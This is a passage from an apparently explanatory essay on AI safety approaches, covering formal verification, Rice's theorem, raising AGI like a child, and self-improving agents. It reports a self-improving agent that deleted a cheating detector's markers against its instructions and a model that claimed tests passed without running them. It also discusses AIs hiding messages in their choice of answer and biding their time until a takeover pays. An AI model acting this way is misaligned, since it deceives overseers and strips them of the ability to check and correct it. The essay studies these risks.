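Guaranteed Safe AI depends on a model of the surroundings, the part that worried Barwise. Goertzel made the objection more generally in the 2010 post that the IEET republished. Real computers obey the laws of physics, and physicists sometimes revise those laws, so a proof based on today's physics could become irrelevant. He added that nobody can prove that aliens are not waiting to attack once humans become intelligent enough. These possibilities rule out certainty about the future, but they affect tests, experience and every other source of confidence equally, so they are no reason to prefer another method to proof.

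In 2024, Andrew Dickson gave the more practical example of the software that landed NASA's *Perseverance* rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory checked it with a verification tool, which could show that certain errors in the code would not make the software fail, but not that the rover would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. Dickson noted that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and that one analysis attributed roughly 20 per cent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from 50 per cent to about 40 per cent, which is a worthwhile improvement but not a guarantee of a safe landing.

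Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing software, doubts that a world model solves this problem. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he told supporters of the approach that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers list the dangers that worry them and examine each one directly.

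Ammann, the director of Safeguarded AI, replied to the critics that moving a problem can be useful if it becomes easier to inspect. Every safety method depends on beliefs about the world that could be false, Ammann argued, but the makers of a formal model have to write those beliefs down, so others can challenge them. Ammann also argued that the model has to be sound but doesn't have to be exact.

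The soundness that a safety proof requires is still a demanding standard, and a model can work well for years without meeting it. Ammann mentioned a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, and the engineers approximated it with three extra springs. The simulation was accurate enough for the robot to play well against people, but Ammann acknowledged that nobody had established a limit on how wrong the approximation could be.

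The sharpest disagreement was about machines that make DNA to order, which could help someone produce a dangerous virus. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro hoped to make these machines, among other things, provably safe. Dickson thought this would require simulating several years in the life of a human body, with its 36 trillion cells. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Hatfield-Dodds thought the proposal needed a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

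Omohundro replied that he had meant something much easier to prove. A board of biosafety experts would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show that the machine can make only those. Ammann suggested a claim of intermediate difficulty. A virus must get into a cell to infect it, so researchers could model how each viral protein interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells and check whether any interaction lets the virus in.

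| Claim about the machine | What the proof needs | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It never makes DNA that harms anyone | A model of every way DNA can affect people | Little, if anyone could build the model |
| It never makes a virus that can infect human cells | A sound model of how viruses enter cells | DNA causes harm by another route |
| It never makes a sequence missing from an approved list | A model of the machine and its software | The experts approve a harmful sequence, or somebody tampers with the machine |

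The claims become easier to prove as they cover less. Ammann admitted that the virus model was beyond current abilities and would also reject some useful gene therapies. Omohundro's version leaves the biology to the board. This helps, even if Hatfield-Dodds could fairly say that it only moves the problem, because the experts can take months over a decision, while the machine has to enforce it every time, even against a clever attacker.

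Dickson also argued that a customer who receives a proof about a DNA machine has to know that it describes the machine on her bench, with no hidden changes to its circuits. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the computer at all. Ammann answered that cryptographic signatures can link a proof to specific software, but agreed that the customer must also be able to trust the hardware. So even if anyone can check a proof on paper, someone may still have to physically inspect the hardware before anyone should rely on the proof.

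### What a conditional guarantee is worth

A guarantee that depends on a model can still be valuable, and simple arithmetic shows how valuable. Suppose a verifier proves that a system has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of failing if its world model is right. Suppose also that the engineers see a 2 per cent chance that the model is wrong. In that case the proof offers no protection, so a cautious engineer assumes that the system will fail:

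0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 100% = 2.098%, or about 2.1%

Nearly all of this comes from doubt about the model. The next table shows how the upper limit changes if the engineers improve one thing at a time.

| Improvement | Upper limit on the chance of failure |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1% |
| A proof ten times stronger (0.01% instead of 0.1%) | 2.01% |
| A proof that rules out failure completely when the model is right | 2.0% |
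| Half as much doubt about the model (1% instead of 2%) | 1.1% |
| A monitor and backup that prevent failure in nine out of ten cases where the model is wrong | 0.3% |

In this example, a team that has the proof should stop strengthening it and instead test the model and build the monitor and the backup. Even a real guarantee needs a monitor, though some critics disagree, because the guarantee depends on a condition and the monitor checks whether that condition still holds. Leaving out the monitor because the system is "verified" would repeat the mistake that De Millo and colleagues saw in Euclid. But a monitor helps only if it detects the error in time to act and the backup is safe in conditions that nobody expected.

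The 2 per cent is also an estimate that no theorem supports. Engineers can base such estimates on long experience with bridges or aircraft engines, but they have no comparable record for a model of how society responds to a new AI. If a thousand machines rely on the same model, a mistake in it can affect all of them at once, so the average failure rate may be low even when there is a small chance of a very large disaster.

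A capable AI makes the estimate harder still, because engineers can't use the error rate of ordinary plans to predict that of plans chosen by a powerful search. Suppose a thousand plans pass the verifier, and twenty of them are dangerous because of something the model leaves out. A plan picked at random would be dangerous 2 per cent of the time. An AI whose goal is to cause harm, or that scores better by exploiting the omission, might pick one of the twenty every time.

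Ammann's answer to a related worry could reduce this risk. The worry is that an AI might hide a message in its choice among correct solutions. If 1,024 delivery schedules are equally acceptable, for example, its choice can carry ten bits of information. Ammann proposed that the AI should also have to prove that its solution is the only correct one. It can then only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. This would also prevent it from searching the acceptable plans for a dangerous one. The method suits problems with a single best answer, but not tasks like writing a letter or running a company, where many answers are acceptable. For those, Ammann suggested that designers could instead limit how much freedom the AI has in choosing.

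### Can anyone write down what "safe" means?

Researchers with a perfect world model would still need to specify what counts as safe. Goertzel argued in the same IEET post that even if they could prove that a type of AGI will achieve some precise goal, they would not know how to turn the everyday idea of safety into such a goal. Human value, he wrote, is "nebulous and fuzzy and ever-shifting". People understand it mainly through empathy and experience, so he thought an AI would learn it best by interacting with them, a process that does not easily produce guarantees.

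The difficulty affects ordinary software too. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith discussed systems that warn of a nuclear attack. A verifier might prove that a program raises the voltage on a certain wire in the specified circumstances, but the public wants assurance that the missile launches only if the attack is real. Smith described an incident in which an operator loaded a training tape simulating a full-scale Soviet attack onto a computer that was then automatically put to real use. A program can process such a tape exactly as its specification requires.

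Richard Hill, one of the letter-writers in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, thought bad specifications were the more expensive problem. He cited a survey of 69 computing departments, which spent 48 per cent of their staff time maintaining and improving existing programs. Emergency fixes and routine debugging took 17 per cent of that time, while improvements requested by users took 40 per cent. Some of those users had changed their minds, so the figures do not measure faulty specifications directly, but they do show that requirements often changed after the programs were written.

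The best reply to Goertzel is that many useful guarantees don't require a definition of human value. For example, an electricity grid has to keep its voltage and frequency within known limits, which engineers can specify without settling any ethical question. Ammann described Guaranteed Safe AI as a way to specify which states a system must avoid in a particular setting. Others can read and criticise such a specification, whereas nobody knows exactly how general principles given to a language model will affect its behaviour.

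Ammann also accepted that the method does not suit chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. Dickson gave the example of misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people when it is shown out of context, and a chatbot's makers cannot know who will repeat its answers or where. They would have to decide which people to model before they could prove that none of them will form a false belief.

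Software that affects other software can raise the same problem. A programmer can prove that her program never reads the wrong part of its memory. But the program may also send harmless requests to a database on the internet, and an unusual sequence of them may trigger a fault nobody has discovered. To prove that this will never happen, she would need a description of every system her program might reach, including its unknown faults.

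Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI say the world needs guarantees because future AIs may understand and manipulate people, or copy themselves onto other computers. But when critics ask whether guarantees are possible, the supporters' most convincing examples are power grids, supply chains and verified software. A proof about a grid controller does not protect an operator from a persuasive AI that talks to her. Restricting the AI to grid control, with no conversation, would help, but it would give up much of what people want from a general AI.

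Goertzel's objection therefore works against any plan to prove that an AGI is good for humanity in general, but it does little to weaken a guarantee that a particular controller will keep a grid within its limits. Several such guarantees could protect a great deal of critical infrastructure, though someone would still have to consider what an AI might do through anything the guarantees don't cover.

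### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some people think it is mathematically impossible to prove an AI safe, usually because of a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what a program does rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it.

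Suppose someone has a perfect checker that can determine, for any program, whether it will ever print the word "launch".

1. Take any program P. It may eventually finish, or it may run forever.
2. Write a program Q that runs P with its output hidden, and prints "launch" if P finishes.
3. Q prints "launch" exactly when P finishes, so the checker's verdict on Q shows whether P will finish.
4. The owner can therefore test whether any program finishes. She writes a program D that applies this test to D itself and then does the opposite. If the test predicts that D will finish, D runs forever. If the test predicts that D will run forever, D finishes.
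5. The test is wrong about D either way, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

The theorem rules out an inspector that can check any program, always finishes, and never makes a mistake, but it still allows proofs about particular programs. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that only counts down from ten to zero will finish.

It also doesn't rule out an inspector that sometimes answers "I don't know", as Omohundro pointed out in reply to critics. Engineers don't need to verify arbitrary software, because they can design software to be easy to verify. An inspector can require every program to come with a proof of its safety. The proof has a finite number of steps, and each takes a finite time to check, so the inspector always reaches a decision. It will reject some safe programs whose developers could not find a proof, but that is acceptable for programs that would control a power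 station.

Gabriel de Melo and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They used Rice's theorem to argue that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model meets a given standard of alignment. They proposed building AIs out of operations already proved to be aligned, with a guarantee that the AI always stops after finitely many steps. This avoids the theorem, but the title overstates the result. An AI can do harm before it stops. Operations that are safe on their own can also be dangerous in combination, as two medicines can be, so designers would have to prove that each combination stays safe. Somebody would also still have to define the standard of alignment.

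Rice's theorem matters less for trained networks than people often suppose. A single pass through a network always finishes, so the obstacle to verifying it is time, not undecidability. An AI agent that writes and runs its own programs comes closer to the general case that Rice described, but a gatekeeper could run only the programs that come with a proof. Undecidability is thus the weakest of the main objections to Guaranteed Safe AI, which never depended on being able to check every possible program.

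### If proofs are so useful, why are there so few?

Dickson thought history was evidence against the whole approach. A proof that a drone cannot crash would be worth a fortune, so if such proofs were close to practical, somebody would already be selling one. Companies have invested heavily in self-driving cars and use formal verification to check parts of their software, but none offers a proof that its cars will not crash. De Millo and colleagues made the same argument in 1979, noting that nobody had verified a working system that printed real cheques.

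Omohundro accepted that the rare use of formal methods is some evidence that they are difficult, but he argued that two conditions were changing. Proofs used to take so much expert labour that people attempted them only when the stakes were very high, and AI would soon make them fast and inexpensive to produce. Software would also face much stronger attackers. He said that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, because powerful AIs will find and exploit every weakness.

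Researchers verified an operating-system core thirty years after the 1979 argument, which shows the danger of assuming that a proof is impossible because nobody has produced it yet. AI systems have since begun to write proofs that used to need specialists. Both developments support Omohundro's view of how much work proofs take. His claim about attackers is weaker support for his programme. If it is true, people badly need proofs, but they still lack the world model or the specification that a proof requires.

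Dickson agreed that AI was likely to help prove theorems, but saw much less evidence that it would soon help people model biology or specify harm. He expected that kind of help to come only from an AI far more capable than humans, and therefore too late. Ammann was more hopeful, and expected AI assistants to draft models, search them for contradictions, and show human experts the models' surprising consequences. The experts would keep the final say, because an untrustworthy AI could otherwise introduce an error that suited it.

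De Millo and colleagues warned long ago that comparing a program with its specification is informative only if people derived the two independently. This warning matters more as proofs become easier to produce. Suppose a hospital asks an AI to write a program for an insulin pump, along with the specification and the proof. If the AI has misunderstood how quickly a type of insulin acts, the same mistake may appear in both the program and the specification. The proof checker will then accept a program that gives dangerous doses. To catch the mistake, the hospital needs a doctor to write down the safe limits without seeing the AI's version, and trials that compare the model of the patient with real patients.

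## Can a machine be raised to be safe?

If nobody can write down in advance what a safe AGI should do, people may have to teach it right from wrong, as they teach children. Bieger, Thórisson and Wang, in *Safe Baby AGI* (2015), argue for this in four steps:

1. A general system must adapt. It will face situations its designers did not foresee, and writing even a child's knowledge into it by hand is close to impossible. Its time, energy and information are limited, so it will also make mistakes.
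2. Its conduct depends on its experience as well as its design. Even someone with the full source code cannot predict what it will do over the long term in a complex, unknown environment.
3. It starts weak. When somebody first switches it on, it has no experience, and only the knowledge and resources that people give it.
4. People therefore have great influence over what it learns early on, and education is the best way to use that influence.

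Bieger and colleagues would teach a young AGI peaceful ways to reach its goals, the risks of aggression and the value of relationships. They would keep it away from harmful skills, because an AI is unlikely to consider using a skill it has never practised. They would also watch for signs that it was gathering resources or rapidly improving itself, and let it develop only as far as they felt comfortable.

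The first step is hard to dispute. Even unpredictable behaviour can have provable limits, so the second step does not make mathematical guarantees impossible, though they conclude that it does. The second step also creates a problem for education, because if nobody can predict an AGI's conduct from its code, a teacher cannot simply assume that good lessons will produce good conduct. Education needs only a strong tendency towards good conduct, but somebody still has to show that the tendency exists. The third step fits a system that begins with almost no knowledge, but it fits a language model badly because the model has been trained on a vast amount of human writing before anyone talks to it.

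### What to build and what to teach

Raising an AGI well helps only if its design lets it learn from its upbringing, so Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, combine advice on designing an AGI with advice on raising it. They think no method can guarantee a friendly AGI and aim only to improve the odds. The table groups their nine proposals by what each would mainly change.

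| What it changes | Proposals |
|---|---|
| The architecture | An ability to acquire several kinds of ethical knowledge; a stable hierarchy of goals |
| The upbringing | Ethical teaching suited to the AGI's stage of development; slow early self-improvement with people closely involved; close links to the internet and the people who use it |
| Society and research | Discussions that reconcile opposing human views; a community of AGIs that correct one another; progress in ethical theory alongside software; an early start on serious AGI work |

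The first architectural proposal links ethics to six kinds of memory. Suppose a child in a nursery takes another child's toy in front of a robot. The robot could remember a similar quarrel, sense the distress of the child who lost the toy, reason about fairness, or follow a habit of returning things to their owners. It also has to notice the quarrel and weigh helping against its other goals. Goertzel and Pitt think a mature mind balances all six abilities.

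Goertzel and Pitt deliberately avoid modeling an AGI's goal system on that of humans. People drop goals, pursue several conflicting ones, and often misjudge what they are pursuing. People with great power and no oversight also tend to abuse it. Goertzel and Pitt would give an AGI a few explicit top goals and let it derive the rest. They would connect each top goal to a network of related concepts, so that much of the goal's influence would survive if somebody deleted the goal itself. They admit that other processes in the system could still lead it to act against its stated goals.

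The teaching follows a theory that Goertzel and Stephan Bugaj published in 2008. The theory combines two psychologists' accounts of how people develop morally. Lawrence Kohlberg's is about justice, and Carol Gilligan's is about empathy and relationships.

| Stage | Typical conduct |
|---|---|
| Pre-ethical | Shows empathy at times, but no consistent concern for others |
| Conventional | Understands fairness, rules and law, and feels most for those similar to itself |
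| Mature | Makes its principles consistent, and uses reason to extend empathy to unfamiliar people |
| Enlightened | Doubts its own moral certainty, feels compassion for all sentient beings, and is willing to revise its deepest beliefs |

Teachers would match their lessons to the AGI's stage of development, since a lecture on the nature of justice is useless to an AGI that has not yet learned to share. They should also follow their own principles where the AGI can see them, and explain why they praise or blame it. Goertzel and Pitt planned to have human players teach OpenCog characters in a shared game world, where the characters would at first seek their teacher's approval.

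The stages come from research on humans, and nobody has shown that a machine would pass through them in the same order, or at all. The last stage is also an odd target for safety because it includes a thoughtful approach to civil disobedience. People may admire this in a wise person, but one thing they fear in a powerful AI whose wisdom nobody can check is a readiness to break laws and revise its deepest values.

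### Changes on probation

A good upbringing is of little use if the AGI can later rewrite what it learned. Bas Steunebrink, a researcher at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, worked on this problem with funding from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies. In his project summary, included in the institute's profile *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink* (Kumar, 2016), he points to the idealised assumptions behind proofs and the obstacle from Löb's theorem. He also objects that finding a change that is both useful and provable takes either great foresight or an impossibly long search.

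*Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber, 2016) adds that the utility function itself may be flawed. This criticism applies to the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber himself invented.

Their alternative is experience-based AI, or EXPAI: systems that try out changes and keep or drop them based on the evidence. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Steunebrink, 2017) lists five rules for such changes. Suppose a hospital robot that carries meals to patients sometimes slips, and it treats shiny floors as the likely cause.

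1. The change must be fine-grained. The robot adds one small piece of knowledge, that its wheels slip on shiny floors, and leaves its map, steering and goals alone.
2. It must be additive. The new rule joins the old one, which allows full speed in any empty corridor, and does not overwrite it.
3. It must be tentative. The new rule has little influence at first, so the robot uses it to predict slips but seldom slows down because of it.
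4. The robot must rate it over time. In a month the rule predicts 20 slips, and only 11 happen. A narrower rule, that wheels slip where somebody has just mopped, predicts 12 slips, and the same 11 happen.
5. It must be revertible. The robot drops the first rule and gives the second more influence. Its original driving rule is still there, so it goes back to full speed on floors that are shiny but dry.

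Nobody had to prove anything about floors, and the mistaken rule did little harm. But dropping a rule does not undo the harm it has already caused, such as a scald from spilled soup. The ratings also cover only what somebody measures. If the robot learns that it delivers meals faster when it ignores patients who call out, every quick delivery will seem to confirm the change, unless the hospital also records the unanswered calls.

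Steunebrink and his co-authors would build in some drives that the system cannot delete. They acknowledge that the system might still get around these drives, for example by altering its own hardware, so they want to test whether it understands its constraints and has come to value them. Teachers would put it in situations where a constraint is hard to keep. Depending on the result, they would go on to the next lesson, repeat the last one, or redesign the system.

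Steunebrink thinks an AI's values must stabilise before the "deadline of control", when it can use force or persuasion to stop people from switching it off. After that, he argues, only the AI can control itself. In the same talk, he rejected a proposed principle that any self-modifying AI must retain "verifiable safety of the full new system". He thought it was more important for the AI to understand how a chain of actions can end in breaking an ethical rule.

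The deadline brings him closer to the formal side than his opposition to proof suggests, because Muehlhauser also thought people must get an AI's values right before it becomes too powerful to correct. The two men differed mainly over what would count as evidence of success. The deadline is harder to reconcile with Wang's theory of goal alienation, since values that seem settled at the end of an AI's education might still drift later. Advocates of raising AGI therefore disagree about whether a well-raised AGI's values would ever stop changing.

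### The machines they have built

The system closest to Steunebrink's rules is AERA, short for Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel et al., 2013) describes how AERA starts from a small "seed" and rewrites its own structure as it learns. Its knowledge consists of many small models that predict what will happen next, each scored by how well its predictions match events. To reach a goal, AERA works backwards through a chain of these models until it finds an action it can take now.

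AERA's best-known demonstration was an agent called S1, which Thórisson and colleagues report in *About Understanding* (2016) learned to talk with people about subjects such as recycling. It worked out what words like "it" and "that" referred to, interpreted pointing and other gestures, and took turns. In 73 utterances it made four minor grammatical errors, and the researchers found no mistakes in its other skills. Learning complex grammar by observation is impressive for a system that grows from a seed, but the conversations covered few topics and the experiments did not test ethics.

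Researchers have released several open-source versions of NARS, Wang's reasoning system, and run it on small robots. This work shows that a machine can reason with too little knowledge and time, but not that teachers can give such a machine lasting values.

OpenCog was at an early stage when Goertzel and Pitt described it in 2012. Its game characters had simple drives, such as keeping up their energy, reducing uncertainty and seeking company, but the developers had not yet designed these drives to promote friendliness. A community of AGIs would need something like a way to translate one system's thoughts into another's to notice when a member was going wrong, and OpenCog's method for doing this was still only planned.

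Goertzel's group later began rebuilding OpenCog as Hyperon. *ActPC-Chem* (2024) describes a possible "cognitive kernel" for Hyperon, in which rules that drive the system can rewrite other rules, and compares this with AERA. The proposal suggests that basic parts of Hyperon's design were still undecided at the end of 2024.

By October 2026 none of these projects had produced a machine with anything like the general ability of a small child, so their supporters could not yet test the curriculum of ethical stages on a baby AGI, the kind of mind they had designed it for.

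### Self-improvement by trial

Replacing proof with trial has been easier to test, because it does not require a baby AGI. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system that repeatedly rewrites the code of a programming agent. The agent consists of a language model and the software that gives it tools and instructions, and the system changes only the software.

The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each round then works as follows:

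1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent examines records of its own test attempts and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, and promising agents go on to harder and longer testing.

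For example, the first agent could change a file only by overwriting all of it. One descendant added a tool that replaces a single passage and makes no change if the passage is missing or appears more than once. Agents stay in the archive even if they score lower than their parents, because a bad change may lead to a good one later. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

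After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the agents had become much better at solving two sets of programming problems: SWE-bench, which uses problems from real Python projects, and Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages.

| Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, after replacing the language model with a newer one | 19.0% | 59.5% |
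| Polyglot, using the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |

The last two rows suggest that the agents had not just adapted to one model or one test. Having each improved agent write the next one helped, because progress soon slowed when Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the changes. Results were also worse when they kept only the latest agent instead of an archive.

These changes follow some of Steunebrink's rules, in that they are tentative, the system rates them, and people can restore any earlier agent. But one round of changes can add a whole feature, and a few hundred test problems are a poor substitute for long experience in the world.

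In another experiment, the language model sometimes generated text that imitated tool use instead of using its tools when its input became very long. In one case, its output stated that all the tests had passed, though it had not run any. To catch this, the researchers had the software add markers to the record whenever the agent used a tool. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool it had not used.

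They ran the system for 150 rounds and scored each agent from 0 to 2 for avoiding pretending to use tools. One agent reached 1.67 through real improvements. Another reached 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the markers the detector looked for, although its instructions said to leave them alone. The model could still pretend to use tools, but the detector could no longer find it.

The agents could not see the detector's code while they modified themselves. Zhang and colleagues say that agents cheated more often when they could see it, but describe only this case in detail and give no rate. The case is still a clear warning, because a cheat scored higher than an honest partial solution, and people had to read the code to discover it.

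Proof would not have helped here, because a Gödel machine with the same scoring rule could also have removed the markers after proving that this would raise its score. Learning by trial depends on a good measure of success as much as proof depends on a good specification.

### Where self-improving systems stand in 2026

Later systems have changed both how agents improve and how people select them. In the Huxley-Gödel Machine, Wenyi Wang and colleagues question whether an agent that scores well will also produce good descendants, so they judge an agent by the performance of its whole line of descendants. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), they proved that knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine, under certain assumptions. A real system has to estimate the value from the descendants it has tested.

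The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a problem. *Hyperagents* (2026) goes further and lets an agent rewrite the procedure it uses to make future changes, on tasks beyond programming. This gives the agent more freedom to improve but leaves less of it fixed for people to rely on.

The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that self-improving agents tend to stall once they have learned everything a fixed test can distinguish. The research team's solution, in *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026), also from Cambridge, is to keep the test at one level until the agent masters it, then make it harder automatically. This resembles a school curriculum, but it teaches skill, and a harder test of skill does not show whether the agent is becoming more honest.

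Schlak (2026) reported in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, an article in the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, that by July 2026 no AI could make a complete, improved copy of itself. AI could optimise small parts of its own software, such as code that affects how quickly a model trains. Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, told Schlak that people still choose which part to improve, and that AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results. Jeff Clune, a senior author of the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, gave self-improving AI about a 10 per cent chance of arriving within two years and 50 per cent within five. Clune has a stake in this forecast because he co-founded a company to build self-improving AI.

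### Would there be time for a childhood?

Teachers can help only if the AI stays at a teachable level long enough, and a hard takeoff might leave them only days.

Bieger and colleagues reply that a system needs more hardware, better software, more knowledge or new skills to grow that quickly, and people can control its access to these. They accept that it could gain vast knowledge if it learned to read and had access to the internet, so its keepers should prevent that combination until they are ready. A baby AGI could not charm its guards or hide its intelligence, unlike the brilliant prisoner that critics of confinement usually imagine. Even in dramatic predictions, it does not go from harmless to a threat to humanity in a single step.

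This is a fair answer about the first steps, but a machine could still go through many steps in a short time. If it learned a thousand times faster than a child, it would pass through eighteen years of experience in less than a week. Its teachers could not think any faster, so they would have to make it wait for them.

Goertzel and Pitt also want early self-improvement to go slowly, and would give the AGI a strong motive to consult people before it changes itself. They concede that a community of AGIs could not protect anyone from a member that suddenly became far more powerful than the rest. But they also argue that governments will not manage to ban AGI, because any country that held back would lose out to its rivals. Developers under the same pressure would be tempted to rush an AGI's early development. Their answer is to start early, while computers and tools are still too weak for rapid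 progress. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2012, because hardware has improved over the fourteen years since.

The Darwin Gödel Machine took two weeks and a lot of computing to improve the software around a fixed model, which mildly supports the view that progress will be gradual. But it is weak evidence about systems that can change their underlying model, because it could not change its own.

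### Would good conduct last?

An AI might also behave well only while it is weak. Bieger and colleagues consider an AI that "lays in wait" for a chance to attack. They argue that it would know it could fail, and that failure might lead to its destruction. Even researching the subject could expose it, and it could not rule out that a more powerful AI was also waiting.

These are all reasons for the AI to be cautious, and they weaken as it grows stronger. Suppose an AI values continued cooperation at 10 points, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. If a takeover has a 5 per cent chance of success, an attempt is worth 5 points on average, so the AI cooperates. If the chance rises to 20 per cent, an attempt is worth 20 points, so the AI attacks. Its values have not changed, and until then it behaved like an AI that really cared about people.

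Steunebrink's deadline is meant to deal with this danger, since an AI with settled values would not reconsider them when it became strong. Testing early makes sense, before a system is clever enough to deceive its teachers. But the teachers need to know when that ability appears, and a system that has just acquired it may be the hardest to assess. A system whose first goal is its teacher's approval has a further reason to appear good.

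Another weakness of the comparison with children is that a child is born with a human nature that teachers don't have to supply. The same home can affect different minds very differently. In the early 1930s, the psychologist Winthrop Kellogg and his wife Luella raised a young chimpanzee alongside their infant son for nine months. The chimpanzee learned to obey many spoken commands but never learned to speak.

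Goertzel and Pitt accept this point. They trace human empathy partly to a baby's physical contact with its parents and to people's ability to breathe in time with one another. A text program or a metal robot has neither. They conclude that designers should give an AGI explicit goals instead of a copy of human motivation. This moves some of the responsibility from the teacher back to the designer, who must choose the right goals before teaching begins. Mark Waser, whom Bieger and colleagues cite, argues that a drive towards cooperation belongs among the basic drives of any advanced AI. If he is right, a teacher could build on that drive, but nobody has yet shown that it would appear unless a designer put it there.

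### Is an uncertain upbringing a reason not to build?

In their 2012 exchange, Muehlhauser and Wang also disagreed about what to do while the outcome is uncertain. Muehlhauser wanted to speed up safety research and slow down work on making AGI more capable. Wang thought that nobody yet had the evidence to ask others to slow down, and that banning research because of imaginary risks does as much damage as risky research. He expected people to learn how to educate AGIs mostly by interacting with young ones. Muehlhauser asked whether the same reasoning would justify making a bird flu virus more deadly to humans to learn about safety.

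One reader of the exchange accepted Wang's comparison with raising a child but drew the opposite conclusion. People are bad at raising children, the reader wrote, and an AGI would lack the drives and physical limits that make most humans fairly predictable. The reader argued that if nobody can make an AGI safe, that may be a reason to stop funding safety research, but not a reason to keep building AGI.

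Others replied that most children grow up to be average people, not tyrants, and that society does not fear its most intelligent members. Someone then asked how dangerous an average person would be if they had far more power than any human has. That question is hard to dismiss, because even the cleverest people depend on others and cannot copy themselves.

Wang's argument supports building small, weak systems and studying them closely, but not making them powerful before anyone understands how they respond to teaching. Bieger and colleagues do not ask for that either. A pause at each stage would partly satisfy both positions, if developers kept to it.

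Another reply was that people could control an AGI's upbringing far more completely than any parent controls a child's. They could save copies of the AGI at every stage, put it through the same temptation a hundred times, and start again if it failed. This could make its education much more reliable. But developers who restart an upbringing until the AI passes are selecting for whatever passes the test. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive worked in a similar way, and the agent with the perfect score had disabled the detector.

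## Would a human-like brain or body make an AI safer?

A child brings a human nature to its upbringing, and a machine does not. Some researchers hope to supply what is missing by modelling an AI on the human brain or by giving it a body. They make three different claims:

- People would find a human-like AI easier to understand, because they already know how minds like their own behave.
- It would be more likely to care about people, because human concern for others comes from the way the brain works.
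- A body would make it safer, because a body has needs and physical limits.

A person can have motives that others understand and a body that others can restrain, yet not care about them. For example, a skilled con man's friends understand greed, and the police can lock him up, but he has no concern for the people he robs.

### Innate drives and learned knowledge

Steven Byrnes gives the most detailed account of how a brain's design might lead it to care about others. He agrees with the learning side that a mind learns nearly everything it knows, but he still expects such a mind to be dangerous. His *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) revises a series he first published in 2022.

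He divides the brain into two parts. One part, mainly the cortex, learns from scratch. It starts with no useful knowledge, like a neural network before training. The other part, centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that evolution built. These circuits supply reward, which is positive for eating when hungry and negative for pain. A toddler who discovers a biscuit tin shows how the parts would work together:

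1. The cortex constantly predicts what the toddler will see, hear and feel next. It learns from its errors and gradually builds a model of the world.
2. The toddler eats a biscuit while hungry, and the innate circuits produce a reward.
3. The brain learns to estimate in advance which situations lead to reward. The sight of the tin is now attractive, though no innate circuit contains the idea of a tin.
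4. The toddler thinks of pushing a chair to the cupboard. The world model predicts that this leads to the tin, the estimate is high, and the toddler does it.

Engineers call this general method model-based reinforcement learning. Byrnes thinks the brain runs a version of it that nobody has invented yet.

He argues that all human desires, including the desire for justice, come directly or indirectly from the innate circuits. One of his reasons comes from MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned to play chess and Go by a method of this family. If its reward were always zero, it would make random moves forever and never start pursuing justice. Another reason is that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, and others that control parenting.

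The point about MuZero is convincing for reinforcement learning, but it applies to people only if the brain works that way. Many evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch and think evolution gave it specialised abilities. If they are right, an engineer who copied only the hypothalamus and brainstem would leave out part of human nature.

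Byrnes thinks an AGI needs to be able to take actions, such as choosing a book and opening it to a certain page, but doesn't need a whole physical body. He gives the example of Christopher Nolan, an acclaimed Irish author and poet who was quadriplegic all his life. He adds that if some feature of the body turned out to be essential, programmers could simulate it.

### What should the reward be?

Programmers who build a brain-like AGI will have to write a reward function, the code that does the job of the brain's innate circuits. They can write any function they like, but Byrnes says nobody knows which one would make the AGI care whether people live or die.

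Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, describes two ways that training an AI with a reward function can go wrong. One is specification gaming, in which the function rewards behavior its designer did not want. For example, an AI playing the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* collected points by driving in circles, with its boat on fire, instead of following the course.

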